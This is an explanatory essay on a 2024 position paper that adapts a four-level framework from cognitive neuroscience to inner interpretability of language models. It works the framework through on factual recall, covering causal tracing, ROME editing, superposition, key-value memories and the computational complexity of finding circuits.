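# Vilas, Adolfi, Poeppel and Roig's framework for inner interpretability, drawn from cognitive neuroscience

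## The problems that interpretability shared with neuroscience by 2024

Inner interpretability research explains a neural network's abilities in terms of its internal parts and operations. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Martina Vilas, Federico Adolfi, David Poeppel and Gemma Roig argue that the field has run into problems that cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce mental abilities, had already faced. They attribute these problems to a lack of agreement on what a mechanistic explanation is, and they adapt a framework from neuroscience to address this. The paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, is a position paper with no new experiments, so much of its argument depends on how closely the two fields resemble each other.

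### Networks, critics and mechanisms

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention part carries information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector that came in. If *h* is the vector of one token, a layer changes it like this:

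$$h_{\text{after}} = h_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The numbers in all these vectors are activations, and the model computes them afresh for every input. The weights stay fixed once training ends.

Researchers can read and overwrite every activation in a model. In ablation, they remove a component's activity, for instance by setting it to zero, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace it with the same component's activity on a different input. If the output changes, the component has a causal effect on the model's behaviour.

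By 2024 several critics doubted the value of such experiments. Tilman Räuker and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2023, thought its practices were likely to produce a false sense of understanding and misleading or contradictory claims. They also doubted that the findings would carry over to realistic models and problems, a worry that Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim had raised in 2017. In 2020 Maya Krishnan found it unclear what questions interpretability was meant to answer. Vilas and colleagues take these complaints seriously and add that researchers in a field without clear questions tend to study whatever their tools make easy.

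Vilas, Adolfi, Poeppel and Roig take their standard for an explanation from the philosophy of science. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised in space and time so that together they produce the phenomenon. Craver later warned that verbs such as "encode", "represent" and "produce" sound like activities but can hide the fact that nobody knows what the part does.

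The levels come from vision research. In 1976, Marr and Poggio's *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* proposed four "nearly independent" levels for describing the nervous system: the nature of the computation, the algorithms that carry it out, the commitment of an algorithm to particular mechanisms, and the hardware. In a pocket calculator, the computation is addition, the algorithm adds column by column and carries, the mechanisms are adder circuits and registers, and the hardware is transistors. Marr and Poggio also held that the choice of algorithm depends on the problem and on the mechanisms available, so the levels are not fully independent. Marr's better-known later version has only three levels (computational, algorithmic and implementational). Most neuroscientists accept its value, according to *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive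 Neuroscience*, but they disagree widely about how to organise research around it. Vilas and colleagues return to four levels but change the third.

### Finding a part and explaining an ability

Many interpretability researchers stop once they have found a component that affects the output. Vilas and colleagues object that this identifies an entity but not its activity, meaning what the component does. Their main example is factual recall, the ability to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle".

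In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to find where a GPT model holds such a fact. The method takes three runs. In the first, the model processes the normal prompt and the researchers store its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject, "The Space Needle", which in this example drops the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. In the third, they keep the noise but copy the stored activations back in at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the probability that this restores:

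$$p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

Here *s* is the subject, *r* the relation, *o* the correct answer, and *v* the restored activation at token *t* and layer *ℓ*. On average, the effect was largest in the early and middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, therefore replaces a fact by changing one matrix of MLP weights in that region. By default, ROME edits layer 6 in GPT-J, which has 28 layers and six billion parameters.

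ROME works well, which seemed to confirm the location that tracing had found. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, edited each at nine layers, and compared the success of the edit with the tracing effect at the same layer. They measured success as the rise in the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise. At layer 6 the correlation between success and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

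The 94.7% figure needs care because ROME averaged above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance therefore probably lies between the last layer and the rest, which left tracing little to predict. The wider tests are less open to this objection. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and reinforcing one. The layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task that they had built to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible.

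Vilas and colleagues suggest that researchers using causal tracing may have assigned the MLP layers the wrong operation, because nobody had spelled out step by step how the model arrives at its answer. Hase and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that tracing shows where the model carries the information, while editing depends on where an intervention can best override it. Since every layer adds to the same running vector, a strong enough change at one layer can outweigh what the others contribute. On this reading, tracing was sound, and it correctly identified the last subject token as a good place to edit. Hase and colleagues caution that they tested only two models, neither larger than GPT-J, on short English prompts.

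Later work has mostly strengthened the warning. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness instead of facts. Their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 attention units called heads, and an earlier method had picked out 16 of them as the place where the model represents truthfulness. When Wang and Veitch used that method's edits, the 16 heads clearly beat random ones. They then searched for the best possible edit at each location, and the advantage disappeared. Random sets of 16 heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as retraining across the whole model. Editing a single head was enough for five of the 24 heads drawn at random. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited location is special.

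Researchers who edit knowledge in language models have adjusted how they choose which layers to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) studied models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. Causal tracing identified the same region as in ordinary language models, but edits worked best in layers that overlapped with that region and did not match it exactly. Park and Jo chose their layers by directly measuring the results of edits.

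*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, offers the best support for Vilas and colleagues' own reading. Guo and colleagues started from an account of factual recall in which MLP layers first enrich the tokens of an athlete's name with information about the athlete's sport (lookup), and later components then move that information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer (extraction). Methods like causal tracing, which measure only effects on the output, tend to select the extraction components. Guo and colleagues retrained only the lookup layers, in three models of seven to nine billion parameters, and the changed facts held up better. When they edited selected athletes, the new answer carried over to multiple-choice questions far more often than with any other choice of components. When they then retrained the edited models on half of the original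 facts and tested the other half, about 20% of the supposedly forgotten information came back, against as much as 63% when causal tracing had guided the edit. However, most choices of components did about equally well when they reassigned every athlete in a sport at once, and the relearning test was informative for only one of their tasks. Still, they learned something useful from a component's role in the sequence that they had not learned from its effect on the output.

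Vilas and colleagues compare this problem to a similar one in neuroscience. Researchers had long known which brain circuits are causally involved in speech. According to the paper, they came to understand what each structure does only after they had proposed the computational steps of speech processing, as Gregory Hickok and Poeppel did in 2007. The two cases are alike in the main respect, which is that knowing where an operation happens does not reveal what the operation is. They differ in the evidence available. Researchers can repeat an exact intervention on a network thousands of times, which no one can do with a patient's brain, so they can test a proposed sequence of steps much more directly. The paper also covers the speech research in a single sentence, as a success, and Poeppel, one of the paper's co-authors, is a main figure in that research.

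### The choice of grain

Part of the difficulty with causal tracing may be that it uses the layer as its unit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such experiments, reports tracing results for three prompts about the Eiffel Tower, all with the answer Paris. Tracing picked out layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. This is only one fact, but it suggests that a single layer may be too fine a unit for locating knowledge.

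Vilas and colleagues use "level of abstraction" to mean how finely a researcher describes the implementation. This is different from Marr and Poggio's levels, since a description at the hardware level can be in terms of neurons, groups of neurons or whole layers. They object that interpretability researchers usually adopt the level of abstraction used in earlier studies without considering its consequences.

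A neuron in a network is one coordinate of an activation vector, and much early work assumed that single neurons would stand for single concepts a person could name. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues described another possibility, superposition. A space with *n* coordinates has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are active at once, a network can represent each one with its own direction and have only a little interference between them. A researcher would then look for a feature with direction *v* by computing the dot product *v · h*, where *h* is the whole activation vector, and any single neuron would respond to several unrelated features. Someone who chose neurons as the unit of analysis in advance may wrongly conclude that the network has no clear features.

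Coarser descriptions can also be complete at their own level of detail. Vilas and colleagues cite accounts of factual recall that describe the operations of attention and MLP components without describing individual neurons. They add that finding the most fine-grained explanations of large models may be impossible in practice because the search could take too much computation.

Neuroscientists call this the mapping problem. They have to match the basic operations of the mind to the basic parts of the brain, and the match fails if the parts are the wrong size. Listeners, for example, have to cut a continuous stream of sound into pieces, and speech researchers had long supposed that this segmentation is a basic operation of speech recognition. To see how the brain does it, they found it useful to study oscillations, the rhythmic activity of large groups of neurons, instead of the wiring of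 circuits. On this view, oscillations were the right size because researchers could match them to an operation for which they already had good evidence.

That criterion also applies to networks, and it is better than choosing a unit by habit. But the two changes of unit differ. Moving from circuits to oscillations discards detail and often requires different instruments. Moving from neurons to directions keeps all the detail, because directions are another way of describing the same vector, but it increases the number of candidate units from a few thousand neurons in a layer to an unlimited number of directions. The paper's evidence for oscillations is that they led to productive research, which does not show that they were the correct unit.

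### Starting from the parts

The third problem is where to begin. Top-down researchers start from a defined ability and look for the parts that produce it, while bottom-up researchers start from the parts and work out what they do. Chris Olah, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, has argued for the bottom-up approach. Researchers who search a network for a concept they already have in mind are apt to find something that resembles it, since different mechanisms can produce the same observation. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had documented illusions of this kind in BERT, an earlier language model. Olah proposes studying models "without a priori theories" by breaking the network into the smallest parts possible, observing and perturbing them, and building up from there until their role in the model's behaviour is clear.

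Vilas and colleagues reply that nobody works without assumptions. The researcher must choose which components to study, at what level of detail, what to perturb and which responses to record, and a human usually interprets the result. Automated methods have the same choices built in. Bottom-up work also begins with small networks and simple tasks because these are tractable, and assumes, without any guarantee, that its methods will extend to the large systems people care about.

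Vilas and colleagues use the connectome, a map of all the connections in a nervous system, as their cautionary example from neuroscience. Biologists have had one for the worm *C. elegans* since the 1980s. In *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, Gomez-Marin (2021) says that connectome projects "overpromise and underdeliver", and that the worm's map has revealed virtually nothing about why the worm behaves as it does. One circuit can serve several functions, and several circuits can serve the same function. The map also leaves out the signals that pass along the connections and the chemicals that alter how readily neurons fire. The neuroscientist Anthony Movshon likewise said that the worm's "connectome by itself has not explained anything".

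Both men grant that the map has helped people design experiments. *Meeting the brain on its own terms* makes a stronger case for the map by comparing it to the human genome. Only about 1% of the genome codes for protein, which was the original idea of a gene, but mapping the rest revealed regulatory elements that mattered more than expected. A full wiring map might likewise reveal patterns that current ideas about cognition cannot describe. *A Student's Guide to Neural Circuit Tracing* argues that connections alone will not explain how brains work, but that they can give clues when combined with data on cell types, signals and synapse strength.

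Less of this applies to artificial networks than the paper implies. A researcher who has a model's weights has the complete wiring, the strength of every connection and, for any input, every signal, so most of what Gomez-Marin finds missing from a connectome is available. A computer chip is a closer comparison, and Poeppel and Adolfi had used one in 2020. Engineers know everything about a chip's construction, yet when Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscience methods to one that ran old video games, those methods did not recover how it processes information. Complete access removes the gaps in the data, but researchers still have the harder task of getting from a description of the parts to an account of what they are for.

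Neuroscientists have argued over that step for years. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, including Poeppel, made the case for putting behaviour first. New tools let researchers switch circuits on and off to test whether a circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* argues that it is equally important to decompose the behaviour itself carefully, in theory and by experiment. Otherwise, a researcher can know that a circuit matters and have no idea what it contributes. Poeppel and Adolfi illustrate this with the barn owl, which can find prey in the dark by sound alone. Once a researcher has stated that problem, the steadily varying lengths of axons in the owl's brainstem make sense as a way to compare when a sound reaches each ear. Without the problem in mind, researchers would probably have had little reason to measure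 those lengths so closely.

The choice of behaviour is a weak point in this approach. Froemke (2026), in *But What Behavior?*, argues that adaptable species such as rodents and humans may have no "natural" behaviour to start from. Froemke would look instead at which sequences of behaviour let an animal survive and reproduce.

György Buzsáki's objection is more fundamental. He wrote it in 2001, but a journal rejected it, and it appeared almost two decades later in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem* (Buzsáki, 2020). Words such as "attention", "imagination" and "volition" come from philosophy and everyday speech, and nothing guarantees that any of them corresponds to a distinct process in the brain. If a scan found three regions active when people are greedy, he says, a critic could always reply that the task measured stinginess or selfishness. No experiment could settle the dispute, because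 nobody has fixed what "greedy" means. There are also far more such words than brain areas.

Buzsáki's best evidence comes from his own field, where researchers spent half a century trying to say what the theta rhythm, an oscillation in the hippocampus, is for. His first mentor, Endre Grastyán, linked it to orienting towards a stimulus, while Cornelius Vanderwolf linked it to voluntary movement. When someone recorded theta in a motionless animal, the reply was that the animal was planning to move. Researchers tried nearly every term in psychology without reaching a consensus. Buzsáki proposed starting from the brain instead. If researchers record many neurons at once, they can predict when one neuron fires from the activity of its neighbours, and separately from the behaviour they think it represents. The gap between the two predictions measures how badly the behavioural term fits. By 2020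 Buzsáki had conceded that technology cannot rescue the discipline and that observations need theory to organise them, though he still distrusted the inherited vocabulary.

The same distrust is reasonable for language models. "Truthfulness" is a human word, and the heads that Wang and Veitch tested turned out to have no special connection to it.

Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, replied to Buzsáki in the same journal. They share his low opinion of much research on brain and behaviour, including the habit of treating a location as an explanation, but deny that neural evidence ranks above behavioural evidence. Everyday words may be poor guides, but psychologists have broken many of them down into better terms. Units of language such as the syllable and the phoneme have support from comparisons across languages, children's learning, brain injury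 and experiments on comprehension. Poeppel and Adolfi also argue that the brain-first method relies on psychology more than its advocates admit. In what they call the "implementation sandwich", an author previews a mental function, describes the neural activity, and then returns to the mental function to interpret the activity. They find this pattern in Buzsáki's account of sharp wave ripples, which are bursts of hippocampal activity. He interprets the ripples as the brain searching past experience to predict the future, but their timing does not by itself yield that interpretation.

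Poeppel and Adolfi conclude that the two kinds of evidence should have equal standing and that each should correct the other. Researchers generate candidate explanations from observations and existing knowledge, then keep the one that best accounts for everything. Either side may have to change its terms, as physics did before it could be joined to chemistry. They base this argument on examples and on how laboratories work, and nobody has compared the two strategies directly. Vilas and colleagues take the same position on interpretability, where it is harder to put into practice. Psychologists could offer neuroscience well-tested units developed over decades of work on people, but in 2024 nobody had a comparable set for language models, whose abilities researchers mostly knew by the names of benchmarks.

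## The framework of 2024, worked through on factual recall

Vilas and colleagues want an explanation of any ability to cover four levels: the computational problem the system solves, the algorithm it uses, the primitives (basic operations and representations) that make up the algorithm, and how the network's parts implement those primitives. They assembled their account of factual recall from other researchers' experiments, so its value depends on how well those experiments, and newer ones, support it.

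### The computational problem

At this level the researcher states the capacity as a function from inputs to outputs. Vilas and colleagues define a fact as a triple (*S*, *R*, *A*) of subject, relation and attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). A fact domain $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed set of such triples, for instance those of political geography. Factual recall is then this problem, where ⊥ marks the missing attribute:

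$$\text{Input: } (S, R, \bot) \qquad \text{Output: a completion } (S, R, A) \in \mathcal{D}$$

The researcher should also say why the system has the capacity. Here the reason is that people use chatbots in settings where they expect true answers.

The definition is meant to describe a capacity, not just a behaviour. Printing "Paris" after "The capital of France is" is a behaviour, and several different capacities could produce it. An image classifier that separates cats and dogs from objects may seem to have an abstract idea of an animal when it has only learned which backgrounds animals appear against. A model can also take shortcuts in factual recall, such as completing "The Sydney Opera House is in the city of" by copying "Sydney" from the prompt. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, tried to avoid such prompts because they expected copying to use a different mechanism.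 They also tried to avoid facts such as a person's gender, which a model might infer from a first name. The formal definition excludes neither shortcut, since it covers only inputs and outputs. The researcher has to exclude them by choosing the domain and the test prompts carefully.

Vilas and colleagues expect researchers to refine the definition, and one reason to do so is that some facts change over time. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has several true completions, and the definition accepts any of them, so a model that answered "Real Madrid" for every year would satisfy it. Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, therefore add the year as a fourth element. Their experiments suggest that keeping the triple and making the year part of the relation ("played for in 2010") would misdescribe the mechanism. In four models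 of seven to eight billion parameters, they blocked different parts of the prompt from attending to the year. The right answer became less likely when they blocked the subject tokens in the early to middle layers, or the final token from the middle layers onward. Blocking the relation tokens had much less effect. All of their prompts put the year first, so the results might differ for other word orders.

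### The algorithm

A definition of the problem does not determine how a model solves it. Vilas and colleagues propose a procedure that they adapted from Chughtai and colleagues:

$$
\begin{aligned}
H_s &= \text{AttributeBoost}(S)\\
H_{s,r} &= \text{AttributeBoost}(S, R)\\
H_r &= \text{AttributeBoost}(R)\\
H &= \text{AttributeCombine}(H_s, H_{s,r}, H_r)\\
A &= \text{AttributeMax}(H)
\end{aligned}
$$

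AttributeBoost returns a list with one number for every word in the vocabulary, and raises the numbers of words associated with its input. AttributeCombine merges the three lists, and AttributeMax picks the word with the highest number. The following illustration uses invented numbers and combines the lists by addition:

| | Paris | Rome | Euro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost from "France" | 3 | 0 | 2 |
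| Boost from "capital" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Boost from the pair | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total without the terms that depend on the subject | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If a researcher removes only the boost from "France", Paris still scores higher, by 3 to 2. If the researcher also removes the boost from the pair, Paris ties with Rome. The account therefore predicts that when a model loses information about the subject, its wrong answers will still be capitals.

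Chughtai and colleagues had evidence for addition from 106 prompts covering ten relations, mostly in Pythia-2.8b, a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model computes a score for each word from the final state of the running vector. Since every component adds to that vector, the score of an attribute *a* is, apart from a rescaling step, a sum over components:

$$\text{score}(a) \approx \sum_c u_a \cdot c$$

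Here *c* is the output of one component and *u*<sub>*a*</sub> is the vector that the model uses to score *a*. Chughtai and colleagues also split each attention head's contribution according to the tokens it came from. Subject heads drew mainly on the subject and relation heads on the relation, each by more than ten to one, while mixed heads drew on both. Subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%.

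The model's wrong answers fit this account. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", its three highest-scoring words were France (the right answer), Belgium (another country) and Paris (another fact about the tower). But the prediction about capitals is slightly too specific. For "England has the capital city of", the strongest relation head boosted Chicago and Philadelphia as well as London, Paris and Delhi. It seems to respond to cities in general, so a model without subject information might well name a city that is not a capital.

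The procedure also simplifies its source. A boost from the pair suggests that the model looks up France and "capital" together, but Chughtai and colleagues describe a mixed head as making two separate additions, one from each part of the prompt. Later work gives more support to the general idea of addition. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes recall as several mechanisms that add together, and Niwa and colleagues found that the contributions of their two routes for the year also add together.

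### The primitives

To carry out AttributeBoost, Vilas and colleagues propose key-value memory pairs. A key detects a pattern in the input, and its value supplies the associated information. An ordinary MLP layer has this form:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i + b$$

Here *x* is the incoming vector and *b* is a constant. The keys *k*<sub>*i*</sub> come from the layer's first weight matrix and the values *v*<sub>*i*</sub> from its second. The function *f* is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose the vector for "France" matches one key with a strength of 1.5 and another with −0.4. The layer then adds 1.5 times the first value and nothing from the second. If the first value points towards "Paris" and "Euro", the layer has boosted attributes of France.

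Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, examined what the keys and values of a 16-layer language model contain. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the lower ten layers, a value's top-ranked next word almost never matched the word that followed its key's top passage. In the upper layers the match rate rose to about 3.5%, against 0.0004% for a random guess. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differed from every value's. The layer blends many memories, so facts do not correspond one-to-one with keys.

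The equation holds for any MLP of this design, including one with random weights. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of it. That interpretation becomes a claim about factual recall only when someone shows that the keys detect subjects and the values promote their attributes. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) cites a long line of work on finding and editing facts in MLPs as strong evidence that the facts are there. The editing work is the weaker part of that evidence, because Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact.

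In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose a rival primitive, in which a subject's vector already contains all its attributes added together and the MLP selects the one that matches the relation. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. To test their account, they froze a trained MLP, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and rewrote the subject vectors to contain the new attributes. The frozen MLP reached substantial accuracy on the new facts, which an MLP that stored the old facts could not have done.

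This is good evidence about small artificial models. Ravfogel and colleagues showed only that, in five pretrained language models, a linear map can often read attributes from the subject's vector, most accurately 50% to 80% of the way through the network. Both accounts could be true of a large model. Earlier MLP layers could write attributes into the subject's vector, and later components could select among them.

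### Whether primitives need their own level

Vilas and colleagues restore the third level, which Marr's later scheme left out, as a list of basic cognitive parts. They do this because of the mapping problem, which is that a researcher cannot match operations to the parts of a network without a list of each.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, defend the later three-level scheme because each level makes a distinct contribution and has its own methods. A fourth level should meet the same standard. Vilas and colleagues admit in an appendix that the algorithm and the primitives are described in similar vocabulary. They say a step counts as a primitive when theory and evidence indicate that it is a building block of the system.

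That criterion is hard to apply to their own example. One could break a key-value memory down further into matching, thresholding and weighted addition, and the paper gives no rule for where to stop. It defines primitives as the building blocks "without which the phenomena cannot occur", but this is too strict, because recall can occur without key-value pairs that store the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a transformer with no MLP can recall every fact if the subject vectors contain the attributes and there is one attention head for each relation.

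The boundary with the implementation is also less clear than the appendix suggests. According to the appendix, the implementation is easy to recognise because researchers describe it in the terms of the model's design, such as layers and heads. But the units in the main text can include ones the designers never specified, such as a direction in activation space, while a key is just a row of a weight matrix.

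Treating this level separately is still useful because it shows where people disagree even when they agree about the other levels. Two researchers might accept that a model adds up boosts and that a certain MLP layer matters, but dispute whether the layer stores facts or selects among them. In practice, the most useful sign of a primitive is that it recurs, and Vilas and colleagues point out that key-value systems appear across tasks, models and kinds of layer.

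### The implementation and mutual constraints

At the lowest level, the researcher identifies the parts of the network that carry out the primitives. For key-value memories, Vilas and colleagues name both MLP and attention layers as candidates. They do not expect researchers to work through the levels in order. A finding at one level should narrow the options at the others, and a change at one should lead to revisions at the others.

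The work on years shows how this might happen. Chughtai and colleagues found that MLP layers at the final token boost many attributes that fit the relation, without favouring the correct one. Niwa and colleagues found that upper MLP layers use the year to favour the answer that was true at that time. To account for both findings, a researcher would have to include in the algorithm a boost that depends on the year, and add the year to the inputs in the computational definition.

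The architecture also limits which capacities a model can have. A proposed capacity may be impossible to compute, take too long to compute, or lie outside what a transformer can express. Vilas and colleagues want researchers to check this formally before they look for the mechanism. Simple factual recall easily passes this check, because a fixed, finite set of facts can be written as a table, and a large enough network can store it.

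The check matters more for chains of facts, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" Ravfogel and colleagues analysed chains of *k* links over *N* subjects and *m* relations. They give two designs for a transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps. One has an MLP whose width grows with *N* × *m*, enough to store every fact. The other has vectors whose length grows with *m*<sup>*k*</sup> log *N*, so that each subject's vector contains the answers to all possible chains. With ten relations and five links, *m*<sup>*k*</sup> is 100,000. They also prove a lower bound showing that some such trade-off is unavoidable. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, it needs vectors whose length grows only with *m* log *N* + *k*. A researcher who believes that a small model answers long chains in a single step should therefore first check whether it is large enough, and may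 have to redefine the capacity if it is not.

### Rules for testing

Vilas and colleagues want hypotheses that are specific enough to be proven wrong. Their example hypothesis is that middle MLP layers use key-value pairs to extract a subject's attributes at the subject tokens. If so, some keys should respond strongly to those tokens, and the values paired with those keys should promote the subject's attributes. At a minimum, this prediction has to differ from what an untrained network would show. The random guess that Geva and colleagues used for comparison is an easier baseline to beat.

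Researchers should also ask whether another plausible mechanism predicts the same result. Ravfogel and colleagues did this by training a second set of networks whose subject vectors stayed at their random starting values, so that only the other weights could store the facts. Both mechanisms could give the same correct answers, but the two kinds of network made different errors when they were too small to learn everything. At an accuracy of about 57%, 84% of the errors in the ordinary networks were attributes of the right subject for the wrong relation, much like answering "Euro" when asked for the capital of France. In the networks with fixed vectors, the figure was 39%.

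The strictest requirement is a severe test, an idea that Vilas and colleagues take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test of hypothesis *H* is severe if

$$P(\text{the test counts against } H \mid H \text{ is false}) \text{ is high.}$$

One experiment by Chughtai and colleagues comes close. They believed that relation heads ignore the subject, so they swapped the outputs of the top five relation heads between prompts about different athletes. The swap should have hurt performance if the heads carried information about the athlete, but on average it did not. With prompts about countries, one of the two measures fell slightly.

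The severity of a test depends on the method. When a researcher ablates a component, other components often compensate, so a part that matters can look unimportant. Chughtai and colleagues dealt with this by removing only each component's direct contribution to the output scores. Vilas and colleagues recommend trying methods on systems whose design researchers already know, to see whether the methods can expose a false hypothesis. Jonas and Kording tested neuroscience methods this way on a computer chip.

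A good explanation should also cover failures, and should distinguish facts the model never learned from facts it learned but the prompt did not bring out. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), on recall in several languages, reports that adding five solved examples to the prompt significantly improved performance in all of them, so at least some of the failures were due to the prompt.

Vilas and colleagues also want explanations to hold for the varied prompts that real users write. Little of the evidence on recall meets this standard. Chughtai and colleagues put "Fact:" before every prompt, and Niwa and colleagues used one fixed sentence pattern and analysed only facts that the model got right. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) repeated an experiment on GPT-2 in which strengthening certain attention heads helped the model recall a fact instead of copying a false statement from the prompt. The method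 still worked with different sentence structures, but the effect was weaker.

### Whether the explanation carries over

The last set of tests checks for invariance, meaning that the same mechanism appears across subject areas, training runs and model sizes. Even within one model, results vary by subject area. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the direct contribution of the relation heads, the model's loss, a measure of its error, rose by 710% on questions about which country something is in, but by only 11% on questions about the main nutrient in a food.

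The mechanism can also differ in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, a larger model from the same family, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that boosted basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. The head attended only to the relation tokens, but information about the athlete had already moved there. When they blocked that movement, the head boosted the same sports for every athlete. They concluded that the mechanisms they had found may not be universal and that larger models probably use more sophisticated ones.

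Model families may differ even in which kind of layer matters. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to several families, using 100 correctly recalled facts. Early MLP layers appeared to matter most in GPT and LLaMA models, and early attention layers in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen. However, cutting off the attention layers in a follow-up test had little effect. Choe and colleagues decided that this test had not suppressed attention enough, and a stronger intervention then supported their first result. Their explanation is reasonable, but because they chose the stronger intervention after a negative result, it gives weaker support than if they had chosen it in advance.

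If the difference is real, it changes the implementation but might not change the algorithm or the primitives, since attention layers can also act as key-value memories. However, an account that allows either kind of layer is harder to refute. Supporting it for Qwen would require finding key-value pairs for facts in the early attention layers, and Choe and colleagues measured only how much those layers matter.

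### Incomplete explanations and safety

Vilas and colleagues do not expect a single study to meet all these demands. They call an explanation with gaps a mechanistic sketch, and consider it testable and useful as long as the researcher is working towards something more complete. They also treat the framework as provisional. In 2012 Tomaso Poggio suggested adding levels for how a system learns and how evolution shaped that learning, but Vilas and colleagues leave these levels for later because biological evolution has no straightforward counterpart in AI.

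The framework could help people specify which capacities a system should not have, or judge whether its algorithms are acceptable. But in their impact statement, Vilas and colleagues say that other work, such as curating training data and reducing carbon emissions, is more urgent for making AI systems safer and more energy-efficient. They describe the benefits of inner interpretability in this area as "currently more speculative".

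## Later results that bear on the paper's premises

Vilas and colleagues use the problems of neuroscience as a guide to interpretability. This central comparison is much weaker if complete access to a network's weights and activations makes the network much easier to explain than a brain. Adolfi and Vilas examined this possibility with Todd Wareham, a computer scientist.

### The cost of finding a circuit

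Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, collected examples of this belief from psychology, linguistics, neuroscience and AI. They then asked how much computation a researcher with complete access would need to find a circuit. A circuit here is a subset *C* of the neurons in an MLP network *M*, with the connections among them. Given the network, an input *x* and a size limit *u*, the task is to decide whether some circuit satisfies

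$$|C| \le u \quad \text{and} \quad C(x) = M(x)$$

The circuit has to produce the network's output with all the other neurons removed. Adolfi and colleagues proved that this task is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose answers are quick to check. A method is "fast" if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

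The proof turns a known hard problem, deciding whether a group of people includes *k* who all know one another, into a search for a circuit. Adolfi and colleagues build a network with one input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and one output neuron. A pair's neuron becomes active only if the neurons of both people are active, and the output neuron becomes active only if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pair neurons are. For *k* = 3, a circuit of eight neurons (the input, the output, three people and three pairs) can activate the output only if three people all know one another. Anyone who could quickly find small circuits in such networks could therefore quickly find such groups of any size.

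*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to many other questions researchers ask about circuits. The table gives the main results for a single input, or for a given set of inputs in the case of patching and concept neurons.

| What the researcher wants | Result |
|---|---|
| At most *u* neurons that reproduce the output by themselves | Intractable |
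| At most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable |
| At most *k* neurons whose activations, patched in from another input, bring that input's output with them | Intractable |
| At most *k* neurons that include a member of every sufficient circuit | Intractable |
| Whether the output survives the removal of any *k* neurons from a chosen set | Intractable in general, tractable if the chosen set is small |
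| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron known to be essential to it | Tractable |
| Neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and not to another | Tractable |

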